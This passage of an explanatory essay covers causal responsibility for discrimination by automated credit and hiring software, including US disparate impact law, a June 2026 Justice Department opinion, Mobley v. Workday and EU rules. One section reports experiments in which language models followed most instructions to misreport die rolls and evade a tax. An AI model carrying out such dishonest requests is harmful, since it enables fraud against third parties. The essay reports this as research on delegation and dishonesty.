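Law also divides responsibility differently from the formulas. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Each has a responsibility of 1/2, which suggests that each owes $50. But as Chockler and Halpern note, American tort law includes a principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because another also caused the injury. If Billy can't pay, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. A later deliberate act can also relieve an earlier party of legal responsibility.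 If someone drops a lit cigarette near a forest and another person pours oil on the dying fire, a leading legal treatise treats only the second person as the cause of the forest fire, while a causal model may count both.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a fault caused a particular harm. Suppose a biased score raises the refusal rate among creditworthy Black applicants from 20 to 30 per cent and never helps any of them get a loan. A third of those refused would otherwise have got the loan, but no one knows which ones. Chockler and Halpern work through an example about insecticide and colds with the same numbers. Under their method, if each refusal costs an applicant $300, the damage is $100 for each person refused. A court that required each applicant to show that the bias probably caused their own refusal would award nothing to anyone, because the chance is only a third.

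### Dishonesty by delegation

How responsibility is assigned after the fact also affects how people behave beforehand. People may ask for worse things if they expect to be able to deny having asked for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this experimentally in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025).

In their first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so overstating the rolls paid more. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reports to a simple program and were randomly assigned one of three ways to instruct it.

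| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By telling the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern.

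Köbis and colleagues explain the results by the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to face what they are doing, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The method of counting may have exaggerated the last drop, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who turned it at random would have counted as honest 14 per cent of the time. But the researchers got the same main results when they compared the reported numbers, so the method can't explain the whole effect.

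In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They asked for cheating about a quarter of the time, and no more often from machines than from people. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed in 98 per cent of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79 per cent, but about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying.

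In the fourth study, participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35 per cent tax, which went to the Red Cross. The models followed about 60 per cent of instructions to declare nothing. Across both tasks, human agents followed only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating. People also intended slightly more evasion when they instructed a machine. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent.

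Warnings to the models helped, but in the die-roll task a general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on most of them. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting the rolls, added at the end of the user's message. A developer can't write such a ban for every task.

The stakes were a few cents, and developers have since replaced all four models, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about current systems. The finding about vague goals is more likely to last because it concerns people, though it may not hold for every kind of delegation. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect in a game where a group faces a shared risk. It also cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who delegated a decision about sharing money tended to choose agents who would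 give the least away, so using a go-between to avoid an awkward choice is not new.

A bank manager who tells a vendor to "maximise profit", and never mentions race, is in the position of the person turning the dial. If a different goal would have given the applicant a good score, the manager's choice of goal was a cause of her refusal, however vague the goal was. The vagueness does make it harder to prove what the manager expected, and so to establish blame.

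### What records the analysis needs

All of these methods involve working out what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, and that depends on details that organisations often don't keep. In the first section's worked example, we couldn't say for certain whether the refused applicant would have got the loan if she had been white, because the file didn't record the officer's adjustment.

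To test whether the score was decisive, an investigator needs the applicant's data as the software received it, the model version, the score and the cut-off. To test the officer's role, they need to know what she saw, what she changed, and whether the rules let her change enough to affect the decision. Tracing the refusal to the vendor's choice of data requires the training records and a way to retrain the model without the fault. Assigning blame requires dated evidence of what each party knew, such as test results, warnings and the instructions that set the system's goal.

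Storing every record is expensive, so Kacianka and colleagues use the causal graph to decide what to log. In one example, a drone crashes in bad weather after a pilot takes off without the right permit. They conclude that an investigator who wants to know the pilot's effect on the crash needs records of the pilot's decision, the take-off, the flight and the crash, but not of the weather or the permit. This follows from a graph in which weather influences the pilot but can't bring down a drone by itself. Because real storms can bring down drones, a log designed from that graph would lead investigators to blame pilots for crashes that storms caused. A safer rule is to leave something out of the log only when people with opposing interests agree that it couldn't have mattered.

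The most important things to record are those that influence both an overseer and the system. Kacianka and colleagues imagine a hacker who can interfere with both the pilot and the drone. Unless something detects the hacker, nobody can separate the pilot's effect on the drone from the hacker's. The alternative is to ensure the pilot can affect the drone only through a remote control that the hacker can't reach, and to log what passes through it.

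In a bank, the hidden influence is more likely to be a manager. Suppose a manager tells officers to be stricter in poor districts and, in the same week, has the vendor raise the cut-off there. If the bank logs only scores and final decisions, the officers will seem to have become stricter on their own. The bank should keep the manager's message and have officers record their own view of each application before they see the score. If an officer wrote "approve" and changed it to "refuse" after seeing the score, an investigator can tell that the score changed her mind. Without that note, the investigator couldn't distinguish her refusal from one she would have made anyway.

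## Proving in court that an automated system discriminated

A rejected job applicant knows when she applied and when the rejection arrived, but she rarely has records of what the software did with her application. To win a discrimination case, she must still prove causation, and the cause and effect she must prove depend on the kind of claim she brings.

### Two kinds of causal claim

In a disparate treatment claim, the court asks whether the plaintiff's race or sex caused the decision. The US Supreme Court described the usual test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020): "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A causal model computes a direct effect in the same way, by changing an applicant's race while holding her income and postcode fixed. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, also has a looser test. A worker can win by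 showing that race was one motivating factor among several, but she gets no damages if the employer proves it would have made the same decision anyway.

In a disparate impact claim, the cause is the employer's practice and the effect is the gap between groups. Let π be the present practice, π′ whatever would replace it, and D_π the decision a person gets under π. The gap under π is

G(π) = P(D_π = 1 | A = 1) − P(D_π = 1 | A = 0),

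and the practice contributes G(π) − G(π′). This is a different quantity from the direct, indirect and spurious effects of race, as the invented lender's 12-point gap in average scores shows.

| Practice | Fall in the gap if the lender drops it | How the decomposition labels that part |
|---|---|---|
| Counting income | 10 points | 6 indirect, 4 spurious |
| Five points for a good postcode | 2 points | 2 spurious |

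An analyst can measure a practice's contribution by rerunning the software on the same applicants with one input removed. This avoids most of the philosophical objections to counterfactuals that imagine an applicant of another race. But someone has to specify what would replace the practice, since a lender that stops counting income will need another way to rank people.

In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 Supreme Court case, the plaintiffs said Texas had granted too many tax credits for housing in mostly Black neighbourhoods and too few in white suburbs. The court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but required "robust causality", so that defendants would not be liable for disparities they did not create.

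Appeals courts have since disagreed about what that means. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a park in Virginia required adult residents to prove their legal status. The court accepted that this policy caused a disparity, because a larger share of Latino residents were undocumented. In *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property* (2019), landlords near Dallas refused tenants who paid with housing vouchers, most of whom were Black. A different court faulted the plaintiffs for not showing that the policy had caused most voucher holders to be Black.

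A lender that counts income could use the Dallas ruling to argue that local employers, not the lender, created the income gap. Under the Virginia ruling, it would have to justify counting income. An expert's finding that half the lending gap is indirect could therefore help either side, depending on the court. The Virginia ruling seems closer to the purpose of the law, because a neutral rule nearly always harms one group through an existing difference.

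### A disparate impact claim, step by step

Suppose an employer buys software that screens applications before a recruiter sees them. It passes 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 350 of 1,000 Black applicants. The pass rate for Black applicants is 70 per cent of the rate for white applicants, which is below the four-fifths threshold, and a gap this large is very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

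The plaintiff must then identify the practice responsible. Suppose her expert removes one input, gaps in employment history, and has the software pass the same total number of people. Now 460 white and 390 Black applicants pass. The difference in pass rates has fallen from 15 percentage points to 7, so this input caused 8 points of the original difference.

In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), most of the workers on an Alaskan salmon cannery's production lines were not white, while most of the other staff were white. The Supreme Court held that these figures alone did not make a case, because the plaintiffs had to isolate the particular practices that produced them. Title VII makes an exception to this requirement for decision processes whose elements can't be separated for analysis. A plaintiff might argue that a neural network is such a process and challenge the whole model. The employer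 would presumably answer that anyone can remove the model's inputs one at a time.

If the plaintiff succeeds, the employer must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". *Wards Cove* had left this burden of persuasion with the plaintiff, but Congress reversed that part of the ruling in 1991. Suppose this employer shows that people with gaps in their history are somewhat more likely to quit within a year.

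The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that serves its purpose with less disparate impact. Alternatives are much easier to look for when software makes the decisions than when people do, because a team can train hundreds of models in a day and compare them. The hospital study found an alternative this way when it changed the model's target from cost to illness. But the search requires the training data, which the vendor or the employer usually holds.

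### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, issued its Uniform Guidelines with other agencies in 1978. They treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually with evidence that it predicts or reflects job performance. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the commission's reading of disparate impact was constitutional. On 9 June the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that it was not.

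One argument against disparate-impact liability is that employers who fear liability for a racial gap will make decisions by race to avoid one. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, and then discarded the results. The opinion argues that the threat of liability is constant because nearly every job requirement affects some group unequally, and that the government may not push employers into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government itself to practice. On this view, disparate impact may survive only as a way to "smoke out" probable intentional discrimination.

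To keep the statute constitutional on this view, the Office of Legal Counsel reads each step more strictly against the plaintiff.

| Step | 1978 guidelines | June 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Employer looks for the component responsible | Plaintiff must plead and prove that this practice caused the gap, not outside factors or other practices |
| Business necessity | Employer validates the procedure | Practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful; tests and background checks are presumed job-related |
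| Alternative | Employer investigates alternatives as part of validation | Plaintiff must prove an alternative equally effective, counting cost and other burdens |

The employer in the example would probably win under the opinion. Gaps in employment history have a plausible connection to quitting, so the employer would not need a study. The plaintiff would also fail at the last step if the employer could reasonably dispute the cost or accuracy of the plaintiff's alternative model.

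The main obstacle for the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which created disparate impact liability. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and not only their motives. The Office replies that there was a serious risk that Duke Power did intend to discriminate, since it had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts are striking, but the court did not give them as its reason. The opinion also stretches "necessity" to include what is merely convenient, although it can cite an 1819 Supreme Court decision that read "necessary" that way.

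A test that looks for probable intent is poorly suited to software, because an employer that buys a biased score in good faith doesn't intend to discriminate, and the vendor may not either. The opinion leaves plaintiffs one opening, since it accepts that an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller racial effect permits a strong inference of discrimination. With software, a plaintiff who first obtained the employer's data could sometimes meet even that standard, by producing a model that has a smaller racial effect with the same inputs, cost and accuracy on that data.

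### What the opinion changes

A Justice Department opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind judges. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that workers can still sue them for disparate impact, and that defendants will now use the department's arguments. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* likewise says that the opinion is "not an obituary". The opinion doesn't address age discrimination, because the Constitution doesn't give age the same protection as race.

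Federal agencies have moved faster than the courts. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission plans to withdraw the interpretive part of the Uniform Guidelines in a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, though such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race and sex. The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules, citing the June opinion. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

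The EEOC had already decided to stop investigating complaints based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, its only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the enforcement plan behind that decision and pointed to the growing use of AI tools with "inherent biases" in employment. Her objection is strong because the commission could see patterns across thousands of applications that individual workers can seldom see.

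On 21 July 2026 the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers list their staff by race and sex (Greene, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, 2026). The commission argues that the reports are unnecessary for enforcement and may encourage discrimination. It took comments until 24 August (EEOC, 2026). A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* calls the proposal ironic because employers can use the same figures to defend themselves.

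Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, and the National Law Review notes that employers can still raise the business-necessity defence. But employers lose an official method for proving that defence. Judges may keep applying the guidelines' validation principles even after the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, so an employer that discarded its validation studies could regret it.

A Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, as Mills reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). The applicant still has to prove that there was discrimination.

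### Suing the vendor: Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on hiring software concerns both who can be sued and what the software did. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time, although he was qualified. Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists his claims of disparate impact and intentional discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that it sells software and was not the employer for these jobs.

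Federal law forbids discrimination by an employer's agents as well as by the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, let Mobley's case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company was such an agent. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday's software a task they traditionally did themselves, rejecting some candidates and advancing others. One rejection allegedly reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Lin was concerned that if the law did not cover such agents, a company could escape liability by delegating its hiring decisions. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate.

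At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order established only that the agent theory was legally possible. The theory fits the previous section's analysis of causes, in which a vendor still bears some responsibility when an employer was also involved.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for a group claim over age, which more than 15,000 other applicants have since joined. She later rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law's protection against disparate impact covers only people who already have jobs, as HR Dive reports. In July 2026 she refused to let the company appeal against that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't cover age, so it doesn't apply to the largest group in the case. But the age law gives employers an easier defence, because they need to prove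 only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

Lin's order of 22 June 2026 let claims under California's employment law proceed but dismissed some others. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that the California claims survived because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, so people rejected in other states may be able to rely on California law. Miller (2026), in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, quotes Lin's finding that the plaintiffs had "sufficiently alleged" the company's part in the misconduct. This finding again concerns only the complaint's allegations.

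The order also revived a disability claim by a woman with asthma who had survived cancer. According to HR Dive, her new complaint linked her rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. In causal terms, she alleges discrimination by proxy, in which illness leaves a gap in her work history and the software responds to the gap. To prove it, she will need evidence of what the software used.

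On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse class treatment of the race, sex, age and disability claims and to break up the existing age group. Its arguments, as Bot Mutiny reports them, are largely about causation. The case concerns three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim.

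If that is right, there may be no single practice whose effect a court could measure for everyone. Thousands of people would then have to bring separate cases, each too expensive to justify the likely damages. The plaintiffs' best answer would be logs showing that the same feature scored applicants similarly at many employers. Mills gives 9 March 2027 as the date of the hearing on the age group. As of early December 2026, no court had found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, or that the company was in fact the employers' agent.

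### The European rules

European Union law lowers the claimant's initial burden of proof. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers services such as loans as well as jobs, she must establish facts "from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred. The defendant then has to prove that it did not. EU directives on sex discrimination, and on discrimination at work on other grounds, contain the same rule.

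The Court of Justice of the European Union has long treated opacity as a reason to shift the burden of proof. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer's pay system was so obscure that women could not tell why they earned less. The court held that once they showed lower average pay across a fairly large number of workers, the employer had to prove that the system was fair. The same rule seems to suit a scoring model that nobody will explain. In *Meister* (2012), however, the court decided that a rejected applicant has no right to see the employer's file on the person it hired, although a refusal to disclose anything can count as evidence.

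The court has also dealt with discrimination by district. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, and at normal height elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could still complain, because the measure harmed her too. The court said the measure would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin, and that otherwise the company had to justify it as necessary. White residents who lose points under a redlining score are in much the same position as the shopkeeper.

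Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 extended these limits to a credit agency whose score the lender "draws strongly" on, so a company can no longer avoid them just by having an employee sign off the score. But Article 22 doesn't prohibit discrimination, so a lender can comply with it while using a score that is unfair to women.

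The right to an explanation may be the law's most useful provision for proving a case. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data, and that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be adequate. Such a counterfactual is limited, because changing her recorded income in the formula shows how the score uses income, but not whether her income would have been different had she been a man. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see.

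The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those for hiring and for credit scoring. Providers must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and must design the system to log events automatically and to allow human oversight. Organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act's bans on some practices have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

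The delay matters to claimants because the logs would be evidence. The proposed AI Liability Directive would also have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a causal link in some cases, but the Commission abandoned it in 2025.

### Could a causal analysis serve as evidence?

To decompose a hiring disparity, an expert would need the applications, the scores, the decisions and each applicant's race. Vendors and employers hold most of this data, and often nobody has recorded race. Even in lending, the public mortgage records include race but lack credit scores.

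Companies test their own software for bias, but plaintiffs may not be able to obtain the results. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because the company's lawyers had selected it and used the results in their legal work. The National Law Review advises employers to analyse their workforce data through lawyers for this reason. This is sound advice for employers, but it means that the people best placed to discover a biased score can often withhold their findings from the people the score harmed.

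The burden of proof determines which side suffers when data are missing. In the earlier example, applicants' savings might explain a 10-point gap in approvals. If the lender recorded savings, a court can work out how much of the gap they explain. If it didn't, an American plaintiff may fail because she can't rule savings out, whereas a European claimant may already have established a presumption of discrimination that the lender would then be unable to rebut.

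Disputed assumptions would not automatically keep a causal analysis out of an American court. Judges have accepted regressions in discrimination cases for decades, and in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986) the Supreme Court held that leaving out some variables normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, not whether the court may consider it. An expert must still show that the method is reliable and suits the facts. An expert who took the arrows in a causal graph from a causal discovery algorithm and couldn't defend them would struggle to show this.

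Courts also have some experience with mediators, under the name "tainted variables". In pay cases, an employer may want to compare only men and women of the same rank. Women reply that rank is tainted because the employer decides whom to promote. If a court agrees, the comparison leaves out rank. A causal graph would make that argument more precise by showing that rank lies on a path from sex to pay and that the employer controls part of the path, but it wouldn't show whether the promotions were fair.

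Averages are harder to use in a claim about one person. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a study of Georgia murder cases that adjusted for 39 other factors found that killers of white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as killers of Black victims. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but still upheld Warren McCleskey's death sentence, because the figures did not prove that anyone had discriminated in his case. Such statistics work better in claims by large groups of workers, and even under the June 2026 opinion they can be one form of evidence that an employer discriminates as a regular practice.

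In a disparate impact case, the effect of removing a practice is usually better evidence than a decomposition of the effect of race. It shows whether the practice causes the disparity, which is the test in the statute, and the other side can check it by rerunning the software. The decomposition becomes useful when the defendant attributes the gap to an innocent factor, such as savings, and the court has to decide how much of the gap that factor explains.

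A judge could ask both experts to state their causal graphs and repeat their analysis using each other's. Suppose the direct effect of race is 5 points under the plaintiff's graph and 3 under the lender's. Both results imply that race affected the decisions, so the court can find that it did without choosing between the graphs. If the effect is zero under the lender's graph and the judge finds the two graphs equally credible, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. An American plaintiff would lose, while a European claimant who had already raised a presumption of discrimination would win.
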